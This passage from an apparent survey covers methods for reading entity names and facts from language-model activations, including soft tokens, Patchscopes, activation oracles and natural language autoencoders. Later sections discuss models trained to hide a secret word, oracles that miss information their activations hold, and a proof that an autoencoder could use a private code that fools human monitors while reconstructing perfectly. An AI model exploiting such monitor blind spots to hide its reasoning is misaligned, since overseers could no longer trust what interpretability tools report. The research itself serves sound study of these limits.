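The soft token is too small to have supplied many of the names itself. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how long a text a frozen model can reproduce from one trained input vector. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced up to 1,568 tokens, but Pythia-2.8B, whose vectors are as wide as Phi-2's, reproduced only 128. At three tokens per name, 128 tokens would hold about 43 names, and the training samples contain 7,820 different ones. The soft token can still make the model more likely to predict the kind of name that appears in the news. Training a soft token on a model with random weights would be a further check on whether the token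 supplies the names.

Morand and colleagues also replaced $z^{\ell}$ with random noise and trained the noise until the model generated a chosen name. This worked for almost any name of reasonable length, so a single input vector can carry such names. When the probe cannot read one from a real activation, the model either did not keep the name at that position or kept it in a form the probe cannot read.

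### Name frequency and the last token

The best predictor of success was how often a name occurs in the Pile, the text the Pythia models were trained on. The number of tokens in the name mattered less, although longer names also tend to be rarer.

Many of the errors are close to the correct answer. Phi-2 turned "Wenchang" into "Changsha", another Chinese city, and "Roberto Mancini" into "Carlo Mazzone", another figure in Italian football. It also turned "Rangoon" into "Yangon", which is the same city but still counts as a failure. The exact-match score therefore understates how often the vector identifies the right entity.

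It may also overstate how much of the name the middle layers hold. At layer 0, $z$ is just the embedding of the last token, which contains nothing about the tokens before it, yet Phi-2 wrote 33% of the names correctly from this embedding. Some of these names have only one token. In others, the last token must leave few plausible candidates. If we treat 33% as a floor, as Garg did with the spelling of place names, the best middle layer covers

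$$\frac{0.64 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} \approx 0.46$$

of the remaining distance. That is a substantial contribution, but less impressive than the raw score suggests.

### Averages and a cleaning layer

The last token may not be the best place to read a name. Morand and colleagues therefore tried averaging the vectors of all $n$ tokens in it:

$$\bar{z}^{\ell} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i^{\ell}$$

At layer 0, averaging the embeddings of the name's tokens raised the share of exact matches in Phi-2 from 33% to 51%. The average includes every token but loses their order, and in one case "ITALY" came out as "YALIT". The last token's vector from a middle layer did better, at 64%, so it must hold more than an unordered mixture of the name's tokens. Averaging helped in later layers too, but the researchers do the averaging, so the gain doesn't show that the model itself gathers this information in one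 place.

They also trained a linear layer to transform the vector before inserting it:

$$c = Wz^{\ell} + b$$

This also improved name recovery. They describe the step as cleaning, since it could remove what the surrounding text added to the vector and strengthen what belongs to the name. But for Phi-2, the step adds about 6.6 million trainable numbers to a probe that had 2,560. Part of the gain could come from translating middle-layer vectors into a format that the first layer handles better.

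To test how easily a fact could be recovered from a vector, Morand and colleagues trained a linear map from a landmark's vector to its country's vector, using 50 examples, and then had the model write out the result. They kept only facts that the model could state when prompted. The written country was exactly right for 74% of the test landmarks with the plain last-token vector, and results were worse with averaged or cleaned vectors.

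A likely reason is that the vectors hold the spelling of a name and the facts about its bearer in different places. Suppose that only the vector at "Tower" contains a direction $u$ for France. Averaging over $n$ tokens gives

$$u \cdot \bar{z}^{\ell} = \frac{1}{n}\, u \cdot z_n^{\ell},$$

so a name with four tokens keeps a quarter of the signal. A linear map can scale it up again, but it also scales up whatever the other three vectors contribute. The cleaning layer causes a different problem. Its training rewards it only for getting the name right, so it has no reason to preserve the country and may remove it as noise. A vector from which the model can write "Eiffel Tower" more reliably may thus be a worse place to look for France.

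### The Entity Lens

Once trained, a soft token can be paired with the vector at any position, whether or not a name ends there. Morand and colleagues call this the Entity Lens, and it extends the logit lens from single tokens to whole names. In Phi-2, for the phrase "The City of Lights iconic landmark", the lens returned "City of Lights" at "Lights" in layer 6 and "Paris" at the same position in layer 26. At "landmark", it returned "Eiffel Tower" in the last layer.

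These readings need careful interpretation because the soft token makes the model write a name whatever input it receives. For example, the lens returned "the United States of America" from the plain embedding of "of" and "U.S. News & World Report" from that of "The". The readings also don't show when the model linked the City of Lights to Paris, because the vector might contain only the nickname and the second run might then work out the city.

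Another example shows elicitation more clearly. With the text "Gaston Julia and Mandelbrot meet, the latter tells" in front, the lens returned "Mandelbrot" at "latter". Morand and colleagues take this as a sign that the model links the phrase to the right person. But the lens gave the same answer from the plain embedding of "latter", which is identical in every sentence and cannot refer to Mandelbrot, so the name must have come from the text during the second run.

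### Are names special?

Morand and colleagues tested whether the model can write out any recent tokens from a vector. They replaced the names with random three-token sequences from the same texts, each ending at the end of a word, and trained new soft tokens for them. Phi-2 reproduced at most 9% of these sequences without the text and 19% with it, compared with 65% and 93% for names. They conclude that language models develop mechanisms specific to entities, which also work for names absent from training.

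The control does show that a middle-layer vector doesn't keep just any recent tokens in a form the soft token can use. But names differ from arbitrary sequences in other ways. A name is usually a familiar string with its own meaning, while an arbitrary sequence can start in the middle of a word and may never have occurred before. Frequency matters a lot among names, so it could also explain much of this gap. When the text is available, capital letters and word boundaries show where a name begins, but for an arbitrary sequence the model has to count back exactly two tokens. The evidence for names absent from training comes from the setting with the text available, which is easier because copying is enough. Morand and colleagues acknowledge that other meaningful units might behave like names.

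In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took words that Llama-2-7B's tokenizer splits into several tokens and inserted the vector at the last token into the prompt "Repeat this word twice". With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote the full word in 64% of cases, without any trained soft token. About 23% of the words could not be recovered from any layer. The match with the 65% from Morand and colleagues is a coincidence, since the models and texts differ, but the rate for ordinary words is still far above the 9% for arbitrary sequences.

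### Token erasure and the merging of tokens

Names and ordinary words also both lose information about their tokens at the last token. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-2-7B to identify the current token and its neighbours from the vector at each position. They tested the probes on names from 5,063 factual prompts that the model completed correctly. At the last token of a name, the probes' accuracy for both the current and the preceding tokens fell sharply in the early layers. There was no such drop at the first or middle tokens of names, or at other tokens in the prompts. Feucht and colleagues call this drop token erasure, and they also found it in Llama-3-8B and at the ends of ordinary words with several tokens.

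They then searched text for sequences with this pattern, assuming that erasure marks strings the model treats as units. In 500 Wikipedia articles, they found about 1,800 such sequences for Llama-2-7B, of which 45% were names or multi-token words. The sequences for Llama-3-8B included stock phrases such as "thank you for your understanding" and formatting commands. The search missed most names and words, so the lists are only a rough guide to what the model treats as a unit.

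The early layers erase the tokens only in the sense that a linear probe can no longer read them, and the model can still write out the name from a middle layer. A vector that identifies the Eiffel Tower as a whole could let the second run spell out the name using the model's weights. This would explain errors like "Carlo Mazzone", which keeps the type of person but not the spelling. Other errors, such as "GLIS" for "IGLS", look more like leftover pieces in the wrong order. The soft token probably draws on both the entity's identity and leftover pieces of its name.

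Experiments on how models merge tokens suggest the same thing. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) artificially split single-token words, for example "poor" into "po" and "or". They judged each merge by how closely the vector at the last piece resembled the intact word's vector near the end of the model. In Llama-2-7B, "po" and "or" merged well into "poor", but "err" and "or" merged poorly into "error".

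In such pairs, which share their second piece, copying one attention output in the model's second layer from the successful run into the failed one moved the result 53% of the way towards the successful word. When the pairs shared their first piece instead, copying the attention output moved the result only 1% of the way, but copying the same layer's MLP output moved it 53%. Attention therefore brings a signal about the first piece to the last position, and the MLP combines it with the piece already there. Busigin and Pinter found this pattern in all twelve models they tested, although in some it was spread over more layers.

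They also compared split words with ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". On a measure suited to both, copying the attention output had an effect of 50.8% for split words and 6.2% for ordinary pairs. Models therefore treat the pieces of a familiar unit differently from words that are merely adjacent. But this mechanism is for common words, and the method cannot test most names because they have no single-token version for comparison.

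These studies support the idea that models process familiar multi-token units in a special way, but they give little reason to think that names have a separate mechanism. A better test would train soft tokens on names, common phrases and technical terms matched for length and frequency. Including invented, capitalized names would show how much the effect depends on familiarity.

### How much of a name the model completes by itself

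A vector can produce an exact match even if it contains only enough information for the beginning of a name. Once the model has written "E" and "iff", the rest of "Eiffel Tower" is almost certain.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) measured this ability in five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The concepts had two to four tokens, and the prompts hinted at them without naming them. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the concept exactly in 89.9% of cases. The prompt helps, so the figure would probably be lower for a soft token without text. The same tendency can cause errors, as when Phi-2 turned "Major" into "John Major".

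Kuratov and colleagues separate the two contributions by subtraction. They count how many tokens the model predicts correctly with the trained vector and how many it predicts from the preceding text alone:

$$\text{token gain} = C_{\text{with vector}} - C_{\text{without vector}}$$

Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens of a book passage, but the average gain was 1,094 tokens. Applying this measure to names would require subtracting the tokens that the model can already predict using the name's earlier tokens.

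Gong and colleagues avoid the problem with a method called Concept Lens, which uses the model's fluency only to propose candidates. It takes likely first tokens from the activation, has the model complete them, and places each completed candidate in a fixed sentence to get its vector. It then ranks the candidates by how well their vectors agree with the original activation. When the researchers added the right concept to the list, it ranked in the top ten in 80% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the version of the method. Without this addition, the average fell to 36.6% for one version and 54.5% for the other, mainly because the right concept was often missing from the proposed candidates.

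They also tested whether the model uses such vectors. In prompts that required one concept, they removed its vector from the activations and added another concept's vector. The answer for the new concept then appeared among the model's ten most likely tokens in 28% to 61% of trials, compared with at most 5% for random directions. This test provides evidence about whether the model uses the vectors, which reading out a name cannot provide.

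### Where to insert the vector

Soft-token reading assumes that the first layer can process a vector from layer 20. Morand and colleagues state this assumption, and the results partly support it, since the model could hardly have generated 64% of the names from vectors it couldn't process. A soft token trained on layer 20 also produced sensible names for vectors from other layers. A low score at a given layer is harder to interpret. Kaplan and colleagues found that recovery of words declined after layer 7, but the later vectors may still identify the word in a form that the first layer cannot use.

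An earlier method does not need this assumption. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, asked whether a single vector in GPT-J reveals words that the model has yet to write. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", for example, the vector at "in" might already contain "York" as well as "New". They moved this vector into a different prompt at the same layer, while soft-token reading moves it to layer 0:

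$$\text{Future Lens: } \tilde{h}^{\ell} := h^{\ell} \qquad\qquad \text{soft-token reading: } \tilde{h}^{0} := z^{\ell}$$

The new prompt consisted of ten soft tokens, trained separately for each layer. With vectors from the middle layers, the model correctly predicted the token after next more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a baseline built from counts of neighbouring tokens. The test supplied the token in between, so some of this success again comes from the model's ability to continue "New" with "York".

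Inserting the vector at its own layer preserves its format, but only the later layers can then process it, so a vector from a late layer can fail because too little computation remains. In soft-token reading, the first layers can process such a vector incorrectly. Both methods work best with vectors from middle layers, which makes it less likely that this result is an artefact of either method.

Future Lens also found that a single vector reveals names no better than other text. When the upcoming words formed a name with several tokens, accuracy for the token after next was 44%, similar to the overall result or slightly lower. However, this experiment tested names about to appear, not names already read.

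### One entity under several names

Exact matching tests spelling, so it cannot show whether "Rangoon" and "Yangon" lead to the same internal representation. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, approached identity through clustering. They collected vectors for many mentions of about 7,800 entities in five models and checked whether mentions of the same entity lay close together. For each entity, they formed a cluster around the average of its vectors and calculated two shares. Purity, $P$, is the share of the cluster that belongs to the entity, and inverse purity, $I$, is the share of the entity's mentions that fall inside the cluster. They combined them as

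$$F_1 = \frac{2PI}{P + I}$$

which is 1 only if the cluster contains all of the entity's mentions and no others.

Scores summarised across difficulty levels were about 0.8 to 0.9 for names that can refer to several entities. In Llama-2-7B, vectors for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed at layer 0 but clearly separate by layer 8. Scores were lower, at 0.66 to 0.8, for entities with several names. Separation was best about a fifth of the way through the models and declined in later layers.

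Two choices affect what these scores mean. The researchers first reduced the vectors to 20 dimensions with linear discriminant analysis, which uses labels to find the directions that best separate groups, so the labels may account for part of the separation. Static word vectors reduced the same way scored much lower, which suggests that much of the separation came from the models. The researchers also gave the model each sentence twice and took the name's vector from its second appearance, so that it could include information from the words that follow the name. Separation could be worse at the first appearance, when the model has not yet seen those words.

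Poor separation may affect the facts a model states. Sakata and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B when organisations were founded and where they had their headquarters, using different names for the same organisation. The most common answer made up 71% of responses on average for 20 organisations whose names looked alike, and 39% for 20 whose names looked very different. The second group also had less clearly separated vectors, but this does not show that poor separation made the answers less consistent, because the model may have seen some of the names less often in connection with these facts.

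## A second language model as the probe

A soft token can make a model write out the name that an activation represents. A researcher who uses ordinary words instead can ask the model for a fact, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. This takes two models. The measured model produces the activations, and the reader, a language model, receives them and answers questions about them. The two can be copies of the same model.

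### Asking about an activation

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, described a general form of the procedure. For the Eiffel Tower, it could go like this:

1. The measured model processes "The Eiffel Tower", and the researcher saves the vector $h$ at "Tower" after a chosen layer.
2. If the reader is a different model, a trained map $f$ translates the vector. If both models are the same, $f$ can leave $h$ unchanged, and nothing needs training.
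3. The reader processes a new prompt, "The city where X is located is", up to a chosen layer.
4. At that layer, the researcher replaces the vector at "X" with $f(h)$. The reader then computes its remaining layers and writes an answer.

The second model is not given the original text, so it cannot copy from it. This method used no training data, but it clearly outperformed trained probes on six of twelve tasks about facts and common sense and did about as well on five others.

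The answers are also free text, so they can reveal things a fixed list of options would miss. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had a model describe the entity at the last token of "Alexander the Great", layer by layer. The descriptions moved from Great Britain to the Great Depression and then to Alexander, as the model gradually combined the words of the name.

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, developed a similar method at about the same time. They insert the vector at five placeholder tokens in an early layer of Llama-2-70B-Chat and ask the model to summarise the message. As with soft tokens, the reader can continue by itself from what it has already written, so in "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction" perhaps only the mountain came from the vector. Chen and colleagues therefore give each output token $t_i$ a relevancy score:

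$$\text{score}(t_i) = P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_{<i})$$

If the reader writes "the Eiffel Tower in Paris", the score for "Paris" is low because the earlier words already make it likely. If the reader answers "Paris" straight away, the score cannot distinguish a vector that contains the city from one that only identifies the tower, because inserting either one raises the probability of "Paris".

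### Training the reader

Before training, the reader model has never received an activation in place of a word. Latent interpretation tuning, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, trains the reader on questions with known answers. For example, the measured model is told to talk like a pirate, and the reader learns to describe the assistant's tone from that model's activations.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this training to more kinds of task. Their reader, the activation oracle, receives a prompt with one placeholder token per activation, followed by a question such as "In which city is this landmark?" After the reader's second layer, they add the measured model's activation $v_i$ to the vector $h_i$ at each placeholder:

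$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as the one already there. The oracle is trained on about a million examples, including questions about hidden instructions and yes/no questions about texts. In the largest group, around 600,000 examples, it has to predict the words before or after the activations. These examples need no human labels, but they also train the oracle to recover nearby text.

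Natural language autoencoders need neither labelled answers nor a specific question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. A verbalizer writes a short explanation $z$ of an activation $h$, and a reconstructor turns $z$ back into a vector. Training minimises the average error

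$$\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2$$

where $\text{AR}$ is the reconstructor. Before this stage, both models learn from summaries of the input text written by another language model, because otherwise the verbalizer produces nonsense. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

### Two ways to arrive at "Paris"

When a reader outputs "Paris", the vector may have contained the city, or it may have contained only the tower's name and the reader supplied the city from its own weights. In the second case, the measured model may not have retrieved the city, and its weights may not even store it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the insertion can add information. Soft-token reading can also elicit a fact that the vector doesn't contain, but here the prompt is an explicit request for the fact.

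Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how much this matters. They call information privileged if it is accessible from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. In their first test, they gave the reader the original text and the question but no activations, and compared its accuracy with that of Patchscopes and latent interpretation tuning. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which served as both the measured model and the reader.

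| Fact | Trained reader | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Position of an athlete | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Sport of an athlete | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

For Ministral-8B, the averages were 0.61, 0.27 and 0.68. Patchscopes did poorly even though the scoring favoured it. Li and colleagues inserted the vector into each of the reader's layers in turn and counted Patchscopes as correct if any of the outputs contained the answer. The trained reader beat the text-only baseline on both questions about athletes, perhaps partly because it was trained to give short answers and only the first 20 tokens counted.

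The trained reader and the baseline tied, so these results don't establish whether the reader's answers came from facts in the activations. A reader that recovered only the names could score just as well on these questions.

### Recovering the text from activations

Li and colleagues used activation inversion, which reconstructs the input text from activations, to check whether the names are recoverable. They trained separate models to do the reconstruction on 8.8 million passages. They then gave an ordinary copy of Llama the reconstructed text and the question, but not the activations.

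This procedure also averaged 0.64 when given activations from every token at layer 15. Its score on each of the six kinds of fact was within 0.01 of the score with the original text. The activations therefore preserved nearly all the information in the text needed to answer these questions.

With only one token's activation, the better of two inversion models led to an average score of 0.31, while Patchscopes averaged 0.38. The inversion model did better than Patchscopes on currencies (0.44 against 0.31) but much worse on constellations (0.05 against 0.28), so imperfectly recovered text does not explain all of Patchscopes' successes. However, Patchscopes had many attempts at each question, and its average fell to about 0.10 when Li and colleagues restricted it to one source layer and one insertion layer.

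### When the two models know different things

For the next experiment, Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a set of invented people with six attributes each, including a country and a favourite food. To separate the two models' knowledge, they fine-tuned only the measured model on biographies of these people and interviews with them. In one version, the attributes fit the associations of the names. A second version shuffles the attributes, and a third uses made-up names and attributes. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six attributes.

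| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | Trained reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Attributes shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Everything invented | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The trained reader gave the right country for 72% of people when the countries fitted their names, and for 3% when they did not. In the shuffled version, the readers' answers matched the original attributes better than the ones the measured model had learned. Most of Patchscopes' remaining successes were on sports and board games, where repeated attempts can easily hit a common answer. In the third version, both methods scored zero even though the measured model had learned the facts.

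Li and colleagues then taught the invented facts to the reader, using 200 people and at most ten possible values for each attribute.

| Which models learned the facts | Patchscopes | Trained reader |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Only the reader | 0.37 | 0.27 |

If the readers output only facts the measured model had learned, the second row would contain zeros. Some of the correct answers are probably lucky guesses, since there were so few options. But the readers did no worse when the measured model had never learned the facts.

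The readers may not be the only cause of the failures in the first experiment. When both models had learned the invented facts, a linear probe trained on the measured model's activations averaged only 0.25 on new people. The measured model may have learned the facts without making them easy to read from its activations at the names.

### Facts missing from the text

Karvonen and colleagues obtained better results with their own shuffled version of PersonaQA. They fine-tuned several models on 500 biographies and interviews for each of 100 people. The input was only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva", and they asked the oracle for one of her attributes. They had trained the oracle on the original model, before this fine-tuning. In the open models, an untrained reader answered about 5% of the questions correctly, and the fully trained oracle answered about 14%. In Claude Haiku 3.5,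 the oracle answered 35% correctly.

Neither the sentence nor the oracle's weights contain these facts, so any success beyond guessing must come from the activations. It is unclear how much of the oracle's success goes beyond guessing, because training could also have made it a better guesser than the untrained reader. The oracle also missed most of what the models knew, since the models answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly when asked directly.

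Clearer evidence comes from a test called Taboo, in which each measured model has learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) ran identical text through three Taboo models built from the same base model. One verbalizer, trained only on the base model, gave a different reading for each, and recovering the text cannot explain the differences.

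A secret word may be much easier to find than an ordinary fact. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that training on a narrow subject changes a model's activations even on the first few tokens of unrelated text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the difference between a Taboo model's activations and the original model's revealed the word in most cases, and the most informative tokens came before the user's prompt. Finding a word that influences activations almost everywhere is a poor test of whether a probe can find one person's employer among thousands. Karvonen and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by making ordinary chat 90% of the Taboo models' training data.

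The source of an oracle's answer is harder to establish with real knowledge. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, asked Qwen3 about subjects it tends to censor, including the events at Tiananmen Square in 1989. An oracle made from Qwen3 could describe what the model withheld. But an ordinary copy of Qwen3 did about as well from the transcript alone, and the oracle sometimes revealed more when it received no activations, which suggests that its training had weakened the censorship.

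They also tested whether the oracle can detect a difference in the model's state when the words stay the same. They took 54 neutral pieces of text, such as "No, because it's a", that appeared both when a problem was complete and when it lacked information. The oracle classified both cases the same way for 53 of the 54. The later conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, calls for two standard checks, which are tasks that cannot be solved from recovered text and a run without activations.

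Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried to address the problem by changing the oracle's training (*Building Better Activation Oracles*, 2026). They had another language model split the measured model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the measured model's activations on that text. This change raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where chance is 0, and further changes raised it to 0.435.

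Checking whether repeated answers agree can filter out unreliable ones. On the Taboo task, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the cases where at least eight of ten sampled answers agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the cases. For entity facts, agreement is weaker evidence that the fact came from the activations, because an oracle that recovers "Eiffel Tower" and answers from its own knowledge will say "Paris" all ten times.

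### Blind spots

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that trying to fix a mismatch in knowledge by training the oracle on the fine-tuned model's activations can make matters worse. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words and trained an oracle on each copy. The figures below are for models that gave hints and were fine-tuned only on Taboo data.

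| Model on which they trained the oracle | Hidden word named exactly |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

Linear probes could still detect the word inside the oracles that failed to name it, so the information was present in those oracles but missing from their answers. All the oracles did worse on models trained to refuse requests for the secret, and the differences between the oracles were smaller. An oracle's failure to mention a fact is therefore weak evidence that the fact is missing from the activations.

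### What a good reconstruction proves

Natural language autoencoders may still have these problems, even though the reconstructor checks every explanation against the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. For example, the reconstructor is itself a language model, so given only "The Eiffel Tower", it might produce a vector that also contains "Paris".

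Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a related point. Suppose the verbalizer swapped "Paris" and "Rome" in every explanation, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. If $\pi$ is the swap, then

$$\text{AR}(\pi^{-1}(\pi(z))) = \text{AR}(z)$$

The reconstruction would be as good as before, but a person reading the explanations would get both cities wrong. So even a perfect reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that the explanations are true.

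Denamganaï did not find that such private codes explained the errors of real autoencoders, but the autoencoders' explanations were still weak on details. He asked a language model to pick the true account of a conversation from a set in which the false accounts differed by one or two claims. Using shuffled evidence as the baseline, he measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each kind of evidence closed. The autoencoder's explanation closed 12% of the gap for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, while the transcript closed 92% to 100%. Identifying which conversation an account belonged to was much easier.

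Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise found that explanations were more reliable about themes than about details. For text about a Korean dynasty, for instance, an explanation may name a king the text never mentions. This is a serious weakness for entity facts, where the theme might be French landmarks and the detail is the city.

The source of the information is also unclear in their most striking success. They examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. Some of the autoencoder's explanations named the study, even for general prompts. The autoencoder's own training text did not include those documents, but they had built it from the same fine-tuned model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the study.

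Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, compared explanations with the text. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age group of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of an essay writer. For nearly all of 32 ways of asking, the model was more accurate with explanations of four to eight activations than with the text. The explanations clearly beat the text-only baseline, which readers in Li and colleagues' test failed to do on average. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the text contained the necessary clues. The verbalizer may have recovered those clues and drawn the conclusion itself.

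### Attributing a fact to the measured model

Li and colleagues suggest using cases in which the two models would give different answers, and checking whether the reader's answer changes with the activations. Invented people like Anya Briar Forger would make this possible. A researcher could train two copies of a model on the same biographies but shuffle the employers between people in the second set. Copy A would learn that Anya works for Meta, and copy B that she works elsewhere. The reader would come from the original model, which has never heard of her, and would receive activations from a prompt containing only her name. The quantity to measure is

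$$\Delta = P(\text{Meta} \mid h_A, \text{question}) - P(\text{Meta} \mid h_B, \text{question})$$

averaged over many people, with each person's employer in copy A in place of Meta.

Recovering Anya's name cannot produce a consistently positive $\Delta$, because the name is the same in both runs, as are the reader's own knowledge and default guesses. The same employers appear equally often in both copies' fine-tuning data, so a general trace of fine-tuning should not favour the right employer for each person. A clearly positive average would therefore mean that the activations carried information linking people to their employers.

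The reader might still infer the fact instead of reading it directly, for instance by finding "Menlo Park" in the activation and inferring Meta. If $\Delta$ were near zero, the reader could be failing to decode information that is present, so the researcher should also run a linear probe on the same vectors.

Any ordinary language model used as the reader can already answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris without the measured model's activations. One could edit the measured model to place the tower in Rome and leave the reader unedited. If the reader then answered "Paris", the answer would probably come from its own training, while "Rome" would have to come from the edited model's activations. But, as with ROME, a successful edit would not show that the unedited model represents "Paris" at that position.

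## Controls with random weights and random labels

Training two copies of a model on conflicting facts would show where a probe's answers come from, but it is a lot of work. An easier check is to fill part of the system with random numbers, repeat the probing and see how much of the score remains. The explanations this rules out depend on which part is random.

| What researchers randomise | What stays the same | Explanation they test |
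|---|---|---|
| All of the model's weights | The architecture, the input and the probe's training | The probe learned the answers from its labelled examples |
| All layers above trained embeddings | Also whatever the embeddings hold about single tokens | The tokens of the name are enough, and the layers add nothing |
| The probe's starting weights | The trained model and the labels | The score, or a ranking of layers, is a matter of luck |
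| The labels | The trained model and the probe | The probe is flexible enough to memorise any labels at all |

The easiest control is to change the probe's starting weights. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, did this for probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, a 2018 language model with an embedding layer and two recurrent layers above it. With one set of starting weights, the probes scored 97.48% on the first recurrent layer and 97.31% on the second; with another, they scored 97.38% and 97.48%. Differences this small don't show which layer is better. But every run uses the trained model, so this control cannot show whether the model or the probe supplied the information.

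### Random labels and selectivity

In 2019, random labels became a standard way to measure how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, also worked with ELMo and parts of speech, using 45 tags such as noun and verb. For their control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word occurred. If "tower" drew "adverb", it counted as an adverb in every sentence. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, because Hewitt and Liang made them up afterwards. A probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They define

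$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

For a linear probe on ELMo's first recurrent layer, this difference is $97.2 - 71.2 = 26.0$ percentage points. The table compares the linear probe with probes that have one hidden layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
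| 1,000 hidden units, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units is 0.1 points better than the linear probe on real tags and 21.6 points better on random ones, so its tiny advantage on the real task is not evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech nonlinearly. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular method for keeping probes simple, but it did not help here, while shrinking the hidden layer did.

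Control tasks do not carry over directly to entity facts. They work because the same words occur in training and testing, while a good test of an entity probe uses names it has never seen. Suppose we give each landmark a random city and hold out the Eiffel Tower. No probe, however large, could do better than chance on it, so selectivity would be the real accuracy minus chance. To make the control useful, we would have to assign the random labels to something that recurs, such as the last token of the name, so that everything ending in "Tower" gets one city and everything ending in "Bridge" another. That control would measure how well the probe can use the tokens that names share.

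### The case against control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea behind selectivity. They see no difference between a representation that encodes a property and a probe that learns to predict the property from it. In their view, probing estimates the mutual information between a property $T$ and a representation $R$:

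$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the vector, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the loss of a probe $q$, which can never be lower than $H(T \mid R)$. The most accurate probe therefore gives the best estimate of $H(T \mid R)$, and choosing a weaker one because it is bad at memorising makes the estimate worse.

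They also find the control task artificial. It always gives "love" the same tag, although the word can be a noun or a verb. A lookup table of the training words, with a default guess for new ones, solves such a task about as well as anything can. They also ask why a good probe should be bad at memorising words, since that is part of knowing a language.

They accept that their argument has an awkward consequence. If every sentence produces different vectors, one could in principle reconstruct each sentence from its vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about the property as the sentence does, no matter how well the model has learned the language.

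The consequence is even more severe for entity facts, because the name "Eiffel Tower" determines which city the tower is in. A perfect probe would map every landmark's name to its city, so it could return "Paris" from any vector that preserves the name, including one from a random network. Mutual information therefore cannot distinguish a model that has learned the tower's location from one that has only received its name. We want to know whether a limited probe, trained on other landmarks, can find the city. Pimentel and colleagues likewise conclude that the field should study how easily information can be extracted, though they do not offer a measure.

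As a replacement for control tasks they propose control functions, which remove information from the representation and leave the labels alone. Let $\mathbf{c}(R)$ keep only the identity of the word and drop its context. The gain from context is

$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;\mathbf{c}(R))$$

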